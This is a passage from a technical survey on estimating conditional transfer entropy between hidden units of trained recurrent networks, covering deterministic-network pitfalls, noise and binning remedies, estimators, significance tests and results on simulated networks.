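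Some comparisons between links are more robust. The first link outranks the second at every noise level, because both have the same v and the score always rises with w²v. The difference between their scores approaches 1 bit as the noise shrinks, because halving the weight then lowers the score by 1 bit. The ratio of their scores is not useful, because it falls from 2.6 to 1.2 and would eventually approach 1, making every link look about equally strong.

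Even the ranking can change when the sources' variation has different origins. The third link outranks the second at s = 0.1 but comes last at the lower noise levels. The ranking stays the same if every target has the same noise level and no v depends on that level. It also stays the same in a linear network where process noise is the only source of variation. Sinha and Vaidya's equation for the covariance implies that all variances are then proportional to s², so w²v/s² is constant and no score changes. A trained network with both an input and some process noise satisfies neither condition exactly.

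The shape of the noise matters less. For a source spread evenly over an interval of length 1, a weight b and uniform noise of width ε, Surasinghe and Bollt derive a transfer entropy of ln(b/ε) + ε/(2b) nats. With ε = 0.01, that is 5.66 bits for b = 0.5 and 4.67 bits for b = 0.25, so here too, halving the weight lowers the transfer entropy by about one bit.

Bian and Bollt object that noise can hide the differences one wants to measure. In their example, the source lies between 0 and 1, and the target is the fractional part of the source times a whole number, plus uniform noise of width ε. The mutual information between source and target is ln(1/ε) for every multiplier, although a larger multiplier makes the target much harder to predict from an approximate value of the source. The objection is weaker for hidden units. Taking the fractional part keeps the target's range the same for every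 multiplier, but a larger weight spreads a hidden unit's summed input over a wider range, which raises the score.

### Longer histories and faithfulness

In a deterministic network, conditioning on more of the past can remove every real link from the inferred graph, even though Lizier and colleagues recommend using as long a target history as possible.

Suppose i drives j, and we condition on two steps of every unit except i, as well as on the inputs at both steps. We can recover h_i(t−1), the only missing part of the state at t−1, by undoing the tanh in h_j(t), subtracting the contributions of the other units and the input, and dividing by W_ji. That state and the input x(t) then determine h_i(t), so the source adds no information and the score is zero. This works for any nonzero weight, so with exact values, two steps of history are enough to make every direct link score zero, the same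 as a missing link.

Sometimes a long enough input history predicts every unit without data from the other units. *Using Machine Learning to Assess Short Term Causal Dependence* (Banerjee, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) uses a tanh network with the echo state property, which means that runs that start from different states but receive the same input converge. After a while, the state depends only on the inputs so far. If the difference between two runs shrinks by 10% at each step, for instance, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. A network that holds a memory indefinitely lacks this property, but its starting state and inputs together still determine all its later states.

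In a network without input, the target's own past may be enough to predict its next value. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods, based on a theorem by Floris Takens, that reconstruct a deterministic system's whole trajectory from delayed values of one series. Where this works, a long history of the target determines the present value of every source, so even ordinary transfer entropy falls to zero.

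These failures violate faithfulness, one of the assumptions behind the causation entropy theorem. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a broader form of this assumption, in which every conditional independence in the data must follow from the wiring. A deterministic network has many that do not. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) gives the example of a chain in which X drives Y, Y drives Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Y adds no information about Z once X is known, and X adds none once Y is known. The PC algorithm, a standard method that deletes the link between two variables whenever some conditioning set makes them independent, therefore deletes both the X–Z and Y–Z links and leaves Z with no parent.

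In another case, two different wirings fit the data equally well. *Mask2Cause* (2026) gives an example in which Z copies X after one step, and Y copies Z after one more step, with added noise. Y then also equals X from two steps earlier, plus the same noise. A link from Z and a delayed link from X would produce the same recording, so more data would not help. The paper therefore assumes that every variable has at least a little independent noise. A plain recurrent network rules out the delayed link because all its links take one step, but a similar ambiguity remains if two units always have the same value.

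*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations among the ways faithfulness can fail, along with exclusive-or links and paths that cancel each other out. Determinism affects every unit in the network at once and doesn't require the fine balance between paths that may make cancellation rare. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness violations can arise in deterministic systems such as Lorenz's model of convection. Most trained networks are also deterministic.

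### The input as noise and as a common driver

One can leave the network's input out of the analysis or condition on it, and the two choices can give opposite results.

A link's score depends on which inputs one conditions on, and an input left out acts as noise. Take the link with w = 0.5 and v = 0.1, and let the target also receive an independent Gaussian input with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1. If one leaves this input out, it contributes to the sum exactly as process noise with s = 0.1 would, so the score is 0.90 bits. Conditioning on the input at that step makes the score infinite. Conditioning on enough past inputs as well removes the variation in the source, and the score becomes zero.

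Leaving out the input causes another problem, because the input usually reaches many units. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) defines causal sufficiency as the assumption that no unrecorded variable drives two recorded ones. An omitted input that reaches two units violates this assumption. Whether the violation creates false links depends on how the input changes over time. If each input value is independent of earlier ones, the present state carries no information about the next input, and units that share the input will correlate only within the same step.

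If the input is correlated over time, false links appear. Suppose the input x(t) has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps. Unit B equals x(t), and unit C equals x(t) plus a second input, which has variance 1 and is independent from step to step. Neither unit affects the other, but B's present value predicts the next x, which enters C, so the transfer entropy from B to C is 0.21 bits. Conditioning on x(t+1), as Schreiber suggested for a known common driver, reduces it to zero.

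An unrecorded driver can make inferred links much less accurate. Herdeanu and colleagues tested seven inference methods on simulated networks of ten coupled nodes. They scored the methods by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks real links above absent ones. One method, F-PCMCI, uses transfer entropy to shortlist possible parents before further tests. Its AUPR fell from 0.24 to 0.19 when the networks had hidden common drivers. TSCI, which scored best without hidden drivers, fell from 0.36 to 0.18. We can always record the inputs to a trained network, so we can avoid the drop in accuracy that comes from leaving them out.

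Conditioning on the other units brings back the zero-or-infinite problem, and with symbolic inputs the result is likely to be zero. For example, a network that adds binary numbers, like Anselmi's, receives two bits per step, so it has four possible inputs. Ten steps from a fixed starting state can therefore lead to at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, different states. The other units' values determine the source's value unless two input histories give the source different values but leave all the other units the same. If the source's value is determined this way, every direct link scores zero, even when conditioning on only a single step. However, the differences between states may be tiny, so this exact result may not apply to estimates made at a realistic resolution.

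One can also hold the input fixed instead of conditioning on it. When several datasets share the same unrecorded driver, Günther and colleagues compare the datasets at each time step instead of pooling over time. For a hidden-unit analysis, this would mean running the network many times on the same input sequence and comparing the runs at each step. The input could not create a false link because it would not vary between runs. But in a deterministic network, runs from the same starting state are identical and runs from different states may converge, so the method needs process noise to keep the runs different.

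### Restoring a finite score

Each remedy changes what the score means. The least intrusive is to add noise to the recorded next value of the target and leave the other values exact, which is how Surasinghe and Bollt define transfer entropy for a deterministic system. The score then measures how much the source narrows down the target at a resolution the analyst chooses. Adding this noise cannot recover a link when the other units already determine its source, because it doesn't change the network's own activity.

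Adding noise to every recorded value is a worse remedy, because it blurs the units one conditions on. In the earlier linear chain from X through Y to Z, conditioning on Y removed X's influence completely. If one records Y with measurement noise of variance 0.25, X still appears to give 0.05 bits about Z. This false link would not appear if the network were recorded exactly.

Binning activations also limits the resolution. Bian and Bollt prefer it to adding noise because it can separate the cases that noise made equal. In their example, the target is the fractional part of the source times a constant. With 300 equal bins, the transfer entropy is 7.23 bits when the constant is 2 and 4.91 bits when it is 10. They propose a general formula for fine bins but have not proved it, and it requires the target to change at least as fast as the source. A hidden unit with a weight below 1 changes more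 slowly than its source, so the formula does not cover it. For such a link, fine bins have much the same effect as noise. If the source is spread evenly over 100 bins, a weight of 0.5 spreads the target over about 50 of them, which gives 5.64 bits, and a weight of 0.25 gives 4.64 bits.

Coarse binning can make transfer entropy a sensible measure of coupling strength. When Schreiber recorded a deterministic chain as zeros and ones, the transfer entropy at weak coupling grew with the square of the coupling strength. With exact values, it would be infinite at any coupling strength above zero.

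Coarse bins can also create false links. Suppose M is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and drives D, while X always holds a rescaled copy of M and does not drive D. M counts as high above 0.5, but X and D have different scales and count as high when M is above 0.25. When M is in its low bin, D is equally likely to be low or high, and X's bin shows which. X therefore carries 0.5 bits of information about D even after conditioning on M's bin. With exact values, the conditional transfer entropy from X to D would be zero, because M determines X.

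Process noise is different because it gives each unit some variation of its own. If every unit of a linear network receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the other units carry no information about the latest noise in the source, so v is at least s². Each direct link of weight w then scores at least ½ log₂(1 + w²), whatever the noise level. Conditioning on a long history reduces the score to exactly this minimum instead of zero. The minimum is 0.16 bits for a weight of 0.5 and 0.007 bits for a weight of 0.1. Injecting noise also restores the independent variation that faithfulness needs.

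In a tanh network the minimum also depends on how close the source is to its limits, because the source's tanh shrinks its noise there. For small noise and a weight of 0.5, the minimum falls from 0.16 bits when the source is near 0 to about 0.006 bits when it is near 0.9. Near this minimum, the score measures how strongly a link would pass on a small random disturbance. That is a reasonable definition of direct influence, but it differs from how much information the link carries when the network runs undisturbed, so a link that normal activity never uses could still score well.

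Banerjee and colleagues provide the clearest experimental evidence that process noise helps. They simulated 20 coupled copies of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, and inferred the links from the recorded activity. Instead of using transfer entropy, their method estimates the Jacobian from a network trained to predict the system. They also gave it the number of links to find. Without noise, and with small differences between the nodes, it found every link in a typical network with 50 links but failed badly with 100. They attribute the failure to the dynamics becoming simpler. As they added links, the activity occupied fewer dimensions, until it no longer contained enough information to determine the wiring.

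They then simulated identical nodes with 200 links and varied the process noise. At a variance of 10⁻⁹, the method classified 52% of the node pairs correctly, about chance. It classified 75% correctly at 10^(−7.5), and its classification was perfect or nearly perfect at 10⁻⁶. They attribute the improvement to noise pushing the system off its usual trajectories, so that the recording shows how it responds to changes that would otherwise never occur. Because this explanation concerns the data rather than the method, it should also apply to transfer entropy, and probably to trained networks whose activity stays within a few dimensions.

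Measurement noise had the opposite effect. With process noise already present, it made little difference below a variance of about 10⁻⁵, but above that the method made more errors as the variance increased. Nalatore and colleagues similarly found that measurement noise reversed the apparent direction of influence in Granger causality.

Process noise does not help every method. In Herdeanu and colleagues' ten-node networks, it raised the AUPR of three of the seven methods by at most 0.03, with F-PCMCI rising only from 0.24 to 0.25, and left two unchanged. Another method lost 0.03, and TSCI, which reconstructs deterministic trajectories, fell from 0.36 to 0.18. One likely reason for the small gains is that noise in the driving nodes gave the other nodes no variation of their own. As their paper defines these networks, each node that has parents is an exact weighted sum of their signals. With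 a trained network, one can inject independent noise into every unit and still record the activations exactly, which is close to the conditions under which Banerjee and colleagues' method succeeded.

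## Estimating conditional transfer entropy from recorded activations

Conditional transfer entropy is defined by a probability distribution, but a recording of N steps gives only N samples from it. Every estimator therefore makes an assumption about the rest of the distribution, and hidden units tend to violate these assumptions in predictable ways.

### Counting after binning

The simplest estimator sorts each activation into a bin, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and uses the resulting fractions as probabilities. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* that binning blurs the distribution and that the counted fractions differ from the true probabilities.

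Conditioning makes the second error grow quickly. Suppose each unit has two bins and one step of history, and the conditioning set K contains k units. A combination includes the target's next value, its present value, the source's present value and the k values in K, so there are 2^(k+3) possible combinations. That is 8,192 for k = 10 and about 8.4 million for k = 20. To visit each combination ten times on average, the network would have to run for about 82,000 steps when k = 10 and 84 million when k = 20. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in the number of response patterns of recorded neurons.

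A recording that is too short can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose every unit is an independent fair coin, so the true value is zero. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, each setting of the known units occurs about five times, and counting gives about 0.18 bits on average because small samples usually contain some chance association. With k = 20, almost every setting occurs at most once. When a setting occurs only once, the target looks perfectly predictable without the source, so the estimate falls to nearly zero for every link. Even if the target copied the source exactly, making the true value 1 bit, the estimate would be about 0.002 bits. Correlated hidden units visit fewer combinations than independent ones, so this example is close to a worst case.

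### The Gaussian formula

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, variances can replace the counts, as in Granger causality. With the units in K added to both regressions, the score in bits is

T(i→j | K) = ½ log₂( error variance without the source / error variance with it ).

Aste and Di Matteo (2017), in *Sparse Causality Network Retrieval from Short Time Series*, obtain conditional transfer entropy scores for every pair of time series from the inverse of one covariance matrix. A network of 64 units has 128 variables, counting each unit's present and next values, so its covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries. That is far fewer than the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of units.

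The formula detects only linear relations, but a tanh unit's summed input is linear in the activations that feed it. Applying the inverse of tanh to the target's next value gives this summed input without changing the true transfer entropy. In a noiseless network whose activity varies in enough directions, the regression then fits perfectly, but its coefficients are just the recurrent weights W.

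If the activity occupies only a few dimensions, the covariance matrix is nearly singular and small errors in it become large errors in its inverse. A common remedy, ridge regularisation, adds a constant to the diagonal:

Ĵ = ( (1 − γ) S + γ I )⁻¹,

where S is the measured covariance matrix, I the identity matrix and γ a number between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this is the covariance one would obtain by adding independent measurement noise of variance γ/(1 − γ) to every variable. It therefore weakens the conditioning. In the earlier linear chain from X through Y to Z, setting γ to 0.1 gives the absent link from X to Z a score of 0.01 bits, however long the recording.

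### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator, developed by Kraskov and colleagues, uses no bins and doesn't assume Gaussian data. *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) credits Vejmelka and Paluš with a version for conditional mutual information, which can be used to estimate conditional transfer entropy.

1. Treat each time step as a point whose coordinates are the target's next value, the source's present value and the known values, which are the present values of the target and of K.
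2. Find the distance from each point to its m-th nearest neighbour, taking the largest difference in any coordinate as the distance.
3. Count the other points that lie closer than this in the known values alone (n_K), in the known values and the source (n_iK), and in the known values and the target's next value (n_jK).

The estimate is

T ≈ ψ(m) + average of [ ψ(n_K + 1) − ψ(n_iK + 1) − ψ(n_jK + 1) ].

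The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. If the source adds no information, the terms roughly cancel.

The method assumes independent samples, continuous values and a probability density that is nearly constant within each neighbourhood. Kraskov and colleagues recommend an m of 2 to 4 for estimating a value. A larger m reduces random error but increases systematic error. When testing for independence, they found no systematic error, so they allow an m of up to half the number of points.

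Conditioning on many units undermines the assumption of constant density. If 10,000 points are spread evenly in three dimensions, a box that holds four of them spans about 7% of each unit's range. In 13 dimensions (k = 10), it spans about 55%. Knowing a mediating unit's value only to within half its range is little better than knowing whether it is high or low, so the estimate will still include some mediated influence. The problem is smaller if the activity occupies fewer dimensions than there are units.

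Saturated tanh units cause a different problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, a summed input above about 9 gives an activation of exactly 1, so many points can share a coordinate. Kraskov and colleagues warn that such ties make any neighbour-counting method give wrong results, and suggest breaking them by adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰. The activations must first be converted to 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit numbers near 1 are too coarse to represent such a small change. Recording the summed inputs instead avoids most of these ties and spreads out values that the tanh squeezes together. Transforming the data in this way can greatly improve the estimate. On one heavily skewed distribution, KSG failed with the raw values but gave excellent results with their logarithms. For data that are truly part discrete and part continuous, such as activations alongside symbolic inputs, *Conditional Mutual Information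 Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) offers a nearest-neighbour method.

KSG's results depend less on the analyst's settings than those of some other estimators. *infomeasure* (2025), which presents a Python package, compared three estimators on brain recordings. Changing the parameters strongly altered the transfer entropy from two of them but had no effect on KSG's. KSG has also been useful for analyzing a classifier's internal values in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025), although the time steps there are rounds of training instead of steps of a run.

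### When the true value is infinite

A nearest-neighbour estimator always returns a finite number, even for a noiseless link whose true transfer entropy is infinite. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that one form of KSG cannot give a mutual information between two variables above

ψ(N) − ψ(m) − 1/m nats.

With m = 4, the limit is 7.8 bits for 1,000 points and 11.1 bits for 10,000. Each additional bit of true information roughly doubles the number of points needed. Surasinghe and Bollt saw the same difficulty in simulations, where KSG estimates of transfer entropy converged slowly when the noise was small.

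The proof covers mutual information without conditioning, but the conditional formula has a similar limit. Because n_iK + 1 and n_jK + 1 are both at least m, the estimate cannot exceed the average of ψ(n_K + 1) minus ψ(m). This limit falls as K grows, because fewer points have similar values for all the known units. Suppose the source and the known units together determine the target, and the values of all these units are spread evenly. With 10,000 points and m = 4, the limit is roughly 6 bits when K is empty and only about 1 bit when K contains ten units, although the true value is infinite in both cases. A drop in the score after conditioning may therefore come from the estimator, even if the known units mediated none of the influence.

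Gao and colleagues propose a correction that fits a tilted box around each group of neighbours. In their tests with 5,000 points, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, whereas the KSG estimate levelled off. The correction helps when the true value is large but finite, though it only gives a larger arbitrary number when the true value is infinite. Detecting a link is easier than measuring its strength, and they note that the limit is not particularly troubling for tests of independence.

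### Neural-network estimators

Neural estimators learn the relevant distributions, or the differences between them, from the data. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua et al., 2025) reviews the main approaches. One trains a network to maximise a lower bound on the transfer entropy, but the bound can require exponentially large datasets. Another compares the errors of two predictors, only one of which is given the source. Versions of this approach either divide the values into categories or assume a particular form for the distribution.

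TENDE uses a diffusion model instead. It adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to the target's next value and trains a network to estimate, from the noisy value and the histories, the direction in which the probability density increases. The network makes this estimate with and without the source's history. The squared difference between the two estimates, suitably weighted and summed over all noise levels, equals the transfer entropy. The method assumes the series are stationary.

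Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TENDE on two simulated systems with known transfer entropy, mostly using 10,000 samples. Its estimates stayed stable when they added irrelevant dimensions, while those of a competing estimator based on the lower bound varied widely and were sometimes negative. A method that assumed the correct form of distribution also did well. Both systems contained noise, so the tests don't cover noiseless links, the usual case in a trained network. For these links, the sum over noise levels grows without limit as the smallest level approaches zero. Halving that level would add about one bit, so the score would again depend on a setting of the estimator.

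Training a separate network for every history length takes a lot of compute. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single diffusion network whose inputs include the position in the recording and a mask marking which past values it can use. For six source histories and three target histories, this replaces 18 separate fits. Its average error on synthetic systems was 8.3%, the lowest of the methods compared. *ATEMPO* is formulated for one source and one target, but a similar mask could mark which other units are known. One network could then supply all the scores for a greedy search, which would otherwise need a new fit for each conditioning set.

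Neural estimates need independent checks. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that standard neural estimators fail when mutual information is high, and recommends stopping training early, repeating the estimate on subsamples and giving confidence intervals. In *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)*, Finnigan (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict transfer entropy from brain recordings, and its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the reference values. But those reference values were also estimates, made by converting the signals to symbols, so the correlation does not show that either the predictions or the reference values are accurate.

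### Testing whether a score is above zero

A finite recording gives a nonzero score even when there is no link, so we need to know how large a score chance alone would produce. For the Gaussian formula without a link, 2NT approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where N is the number of independent samples and T is the score in nats. The distribution has one degree of freedom for a single source value. In that case, with 10,000 independent samples, a score above 0.0003 bits is significant at the 5% level.

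Other estimators usually need surrogates, which are copies of the source altered to destroy its relation to the target. One can make them by shuffling the source's values in time, or by shifting the series by many steps and wrapping the end around to the beginning. Shifting preserves the source's autocorrelation, which shuffling destroys. The p-value is the fraction of surrogates that give a higher estimate than the real source.

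Surrogates cannot correct for incomplete conditioning, because altering the source also destroys its relation to the mediating units and the input. In the earlier example with coarse bins, a shuffled X would give an estimate close to zero, so the false link from X to D would appear highly significant in the test.

Testing every pair of units adds false links. A network of 64 units has 4,032 ordered pairs, so testing at the 5% level would give about 200 false links if none were real. Aste and Di Matteo tested 9,900 pairs at the 1% level in simulated networks with about 100 real links, which should give almost 100 false links by chance. With ridge regularisation and 20,000 steps, they found 1.06 false links for every real link in the network.

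The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 4,032 pairs, this raises the Gaussian threshold from 0.0003 to 0.0014 bits. A surrogate test would need more than 80,000 surrogates per link, because the smallest p-value it can measure is about one divided by the number of surrogates.

Novelli and colleagues reduce this computation by building the correction into the greedy search. At each step they alter every candidate source, record the highest surrogate score, and repeat. The best real candidate must beat these highest scores at the chosen significance level, which corrects for picking the best of many. For 63 candidates and a 5% level, this amounts to testing each candidate at about 0.08%, but more than 20 surrogates per candidate are enough in principle. When pruning, they do the same with the lowest score. They also correct the final joint test of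 each target's sources for the number of targets.

A fairly strong link can therefore disappear if the target's total incoming transfer is not significant, while a weaker link into another target survives. Novelli and colleagues expect this to matter most when nodes have many sources of similar strength, as is common among hidden units. The computation is also slow. For 70 nodes, 10,000 samples and 200 surrogates, the nearest-neighbour version took up to 250 hours per target on one processor core, or 5 hours on a graphics processor.

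The Gaussian significance threshold falls from 0.0014 bits at 10,000 steps to 0.000014 bits at a million. In a densely connected network with process noise, a long enough run will therefore make nearly every link significant, so the links still have to be ranked by the size of their transfer entropy.

### Short sequences, early steps and repeated inputs

Recordings of trained networks often consist of many short sequences. A thousand sequences of ten steps contain 9,000 transitions, because the last state of one sequence does not lead to the first state of the next. Shifting the source's activations in time works poorly because a ten-step sequence allows only nine shifts. When there are enough sequences, Novelli and colleagues instead swap whole sequences of the source's activations, which keeps the steps within each sequence in order.

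This also helps with early steps, which are rarely stationary. If every sequence starts from the same state and the units then move towards their usual levels, time acts as a common driver, because one unit's activation indicates how far the sequence has progressed and so helps to predict the others. Surrogates exchanged between sequences keep this shared time course, whereas shuffling within a sequence removes it and can make a false link look significant. One can also analyse each step separately across sequences, but then a thousand sequences give only a thousand samples per step. ATEMPO's use of position is a possible compromise because it lets different steps share data.

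Successive states within a sequence aren't independent either. For nearest-neighbour estimates, Novelli and colleagues exclude points close in time from the neighbour search. They set the width of the excluded window to the time over which a series' correlation with its own past falls to about 37%. For a unit that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, that is about ten steps, which is the length of the whole sequence in the example above.

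If the network is deterministic, repeating an input from the same starting state adds no data. A network that adds two five-bit numbers from a fixed starting state can produce only 1,024 different runs. Copies of these runs make the recording look longer than it is, which makes the p-values too small, and they also ruin the nearest-neighbour estimate. If each sequence appears at least five times and m is 4, every point's nearest neighbours are its own copies, at distance zero. All the counts are then zero, and the formula gives every pair of units a score of 2.6 bits, whether or not they are linked. Adding tiny noise to the recording to break the ties lowers all the scores to about zero. Repetitions provide new data only if process noise is injected during the run.

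## How well conditioning recovers known wiring in simulated networks

In a simulated network, the experimenter knows every link and can check an inferred map against them. Conditional transfer entropy does very well on sparse networks with process noise and long recordings. It does less well when nodes are strongly correlated or the estimator assumes the wrong dynamics, and both are likely in a trained network.

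### Small networks of coupled oscillators

Sun and Bollt tested causation entropy on networks of two or three logistic maps, which are simple equations with chaotic solutions. By itself, each node follows x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f(x) = 4x(1 − x). A node that receives links follows

x_i(t+1) = (1 − ε) f(x_i(t)) + ε Σ_j c_ij f(x_j(t)),

where ε is the coupling strength, between 0 and 1, and the link weights c_ij into each node add up to 1. The equations contain no noise, but chaos keeps producing new variation. Sun and Bollt ran each simulation for 100,000 steps, discarded the first 5%, and sorted the values into 16 bins, which keeps the scores finite.

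With two nodes, transfer entropy identified the direction of coupling correctly unless the nodes synchronised. When X drove Y with a coupling below 0.5, transfer entropy was positive from X to Y and zero from Y to X. At higher coupling, the two nodes followed identical trajectories, and transfer entropy was zero in both directions. Sun and Bollt point out that no measure could detect the coupling in that case.

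They then simulated a chain in which Z drives Y and Y drives X, with couplings from 0.2 to 0.4. The transfer entropy from Z to X was positive despite no direct link between them. This false link appears even at a lag of one step because Z's present value depends on its previous one, as in the earlier chain with a slowly changing source. Conditioning on both X and Y reduced the score to nearly zero. The same happened in two other three-node networks that contained this chain and other links.

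The result also held in a version of the chain where each link was active at each step only with probability p. As p increased, the false transfer entropy from Z to X grew, while the causation entropy stayed near zero. This is relevant to trained networks because a link can have no noticeable effect while its target is saturated or an LSTM gate is closed.

Another example shows how much such results can depend on binning. Y's next value depends on X(t+1), the value X takes at the same step. The transfer entropies from X(t) and X(t+1) were both positive and of similar size, but X(t) added almost nothing once Y(t) and X(t+1) were known. Sun and Bollt conclude that X(t) is redundant. With exact values, X(t) determines X(t+1), so X(t+1) would be just as redundant once X(t) was known, and one could not tell from the recording alone which of the two acts on Y.

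These experiments confirm that conditioning works when there is only one other node to condition on, but not that it works in larger networks. The chain involves four variables, which have 65,536 possible combinations of bins. Conditioning on two more nodes would raise that to 16.8 million, far more than the number of steps.

### Random networks with up to 100 nodes

Novelli and colleagues tested their greedy search on random networks of 10 to 100 nodes, each with about three incoming links. They used two kinds of dynamics, one linear and one based on logistic maps, and added independent Gaussian noise to every node at every step. The recordings ranged from 100 to 10,000 steps.

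The inferred maps were scored on precision (the share of inferred links that are real), recall (the share of real links that the method finds) and specificity (the share of absent links that it correctly leaves out). With recordings of 10,000 steps, all three averaged above 98% for both kinds of dynamics, whatever the size of the network. With 1,000 steps or fewer, precision and specificity still averaged above 98%, but recall fell, especially in the larger networks.

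Precision is a more demanding measure than specificity in a sparse network. In a network of 100 nodes with 300 directed links, 9,600 possible links are absent. A method with 98% specificity would add 192 false links, so even if it found every real one, its precision would be 61%.

With a looser significance threshold, the method finds more real links but also more false ones. With 100 steps, loosening the threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered precision by more than five times as much as it raised recall. With 1,000 steps, it raised recall by more than five times as much as it lowered precision. With 10,000 steps, the threshold made little difference.

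The choice of estimator mattered more. Novelli and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour estimator for the logistic maps, and when they replaced it with the Gaussian formula, recall fell at every network size. The Gaussian formula still found over half of the links with 10,000 steps, which is encouraging for a quick first look at a nonlinear network. But because it can miss up to half of the links, failing to find a link is weak evidence that the link is absent.

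### Where the pairwise method does better

Conditioning needs more data, so it can perform worse than ordinary pairwise transfer entropy when the recording is short. Novelli and Lizier (2020), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, compared the two methods on several kinds of network. All the networks in the table have linear dynamics with Gaussian noise except the last, which follows a nonlinear model of activity in brain regions. They applied the Gaussian formula to all of them.

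| Network | Nodes | Share of possible links present | Shorter recording | Method with higher recall in the shorter recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, mostly regular | 100 | 4% | 1,000 steps | Pairwise |
| Ring, mostly rewired at random | 100 | 4% | 1,000 steps | Conditional |
| Scale-free (a few nodes have many links) | 200 | 2% | 1,000 steps | Pairwise, slightly |
| Macaque brain, linear dynamics | 71 | 15% | 1,000 steps | Similar when coupling is weak |
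| Macaque brain, nonlinear dynamics | 76 | 27% | 3,000 steps | Pairwise |

The order changes because a node's sources have more in common in a regular ring than in a randomly rewired one. In a regular ring, a node's neighbours are also linked to each other, so they carry much of the same information about it. This overlap raises each neighbour's pairwise score. Conditioning removes the overlap, which lowers the scores of real links and makes some of them too weak to detect in 1,000 steps. Novelli and Lizier attribute the conditional method's higher recall in the rewired ring to synergy between sources, which pairwise scores do not measure.

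Longer recordings favour conditioning because they make pairwise transfer entropy less precise. Suppose a mediated influence has a pairwise transfer entropy of 0.005 bits. At the significance level that Novelli and Lizier used for 100 nodes, the Gaussian threshold is about 0.011 bits with 1,000 steps and 0.0011 bits with 10,000, so the test rejects the false link in the shorter recording but accepts it in the longer one. Stronger coupling has a similar effect because it raises the scores of mediated influences. With 10,000 steps, the conditional method was the most accurate on all the linear networks.

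A stricter threshold does not make the pairwise method as accurate as conditioning. On the nonlinear macaque network, conditioning found many more real links than the pairwise method did at the same rate of false links. There is also no known way to choose in advance a recording length at which the pairwise method would be precise.

The false links also distort the overall shape of the inferred network. In the scale-free networks, pairwise transfer entropy could give minor nodes more than ten times their true number of incoming links, which made the real hubs hard to identify. Anyone using it to find the most influential hidden units could likewise mistake minor units for hubs. Coarser structure was less affected, and in networks of 100 nodes divided into five groups, both methods accurately estimated how separate the groups were.

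Conditioning was less successful on the nonlinear macaque network. Its precision and specificity were still higher than those of the pairwise method, but it produced more false links than its significance level should have allowed. Novelli and Lizier suggest several reasons, including a linear estimator applied to nonlinear dynamics and data that kept only every thirtieth step of the simulation. With a trained network one can record every step, but the estimator can still be unsuited to the network's dynamics.

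### Strong recurrence and a wrong model

A wrong model causes the most error when units are strongly correlated. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. The error remains even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit. It arises when the inference model differs from the true dynamics, because the method then fails to "explain away" the correlation (attribute it entirely to the connections that do exist).

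For example, suppose A takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and C(t+1) is the sign of A(t) plus noise of variance 0.1. Unit B has no link to C, but A and B share an input that sets their signs, so B(t) is also the sign of A(t) plus separate noise of variance 0.1. The correlation between A and B is 0.85.

Once A is known, B adds nothing about C, so the true conditional transfer entropy from B to C is zero. But the Gaussian formula assumes that C depends linearly on A. The best linear prediction of C is 0.13 A + 0.67 B, because B resembles the sign of A more closely than A itself does. The nonexistent link from B to C therefore scores 0.42 bits, while the real link from A to C scores only 0.10 bits. A greedy search would select B first, pruning would not remove it, and more data would only increase confidence in the false link.

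The error requires both a wrong model and strong correlation. If B's noise had a variance of 10, its correlation with A would be 0.27, and the false link would score only 0.01 bits. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reports a similar contrast. In weakly coupled simulated networks, its method tolerated considerable departures from the assumed model. When a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest, the estimates no longer matched the true wiring, even for the weak connections. But the paper gives a different reason for this, which is that the neurons fired together so often that the recording contained too few distinct patterns, a problem that a better model would not solve.

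The hidden units of trained networks may well be strongly correlated. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) explains that strongly recurrent networks can store a memory as a stable pattern of activity across many neurons. Neurons in the same pattern are active together whether or not they are connected. A hidden state that holds a value over many steps could produce the same kind of correlation.

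Das and Fiete consider a mismatch between model and dynamics inevitable in the real world, but it can be avoided for a plain trained network because the update rule is known. The regression described earlier, which first undoes the tanh, uses the right model, but it recovers only W.

The problem returns when one uses transfer entropy to learn something that W doesn't show, such as which links carry the most information. The Gaussian formula applied to raw activations assumes the wrong dynamics whenever units saturate. A nearest-neighbour estimator assumes no particular function, but its conditioning is incomplete when there are many known units. With either method, false scores should be largest between units with correlated activity, so a high score between two such units is weak evidence of a direct link, even if it is highly significant.

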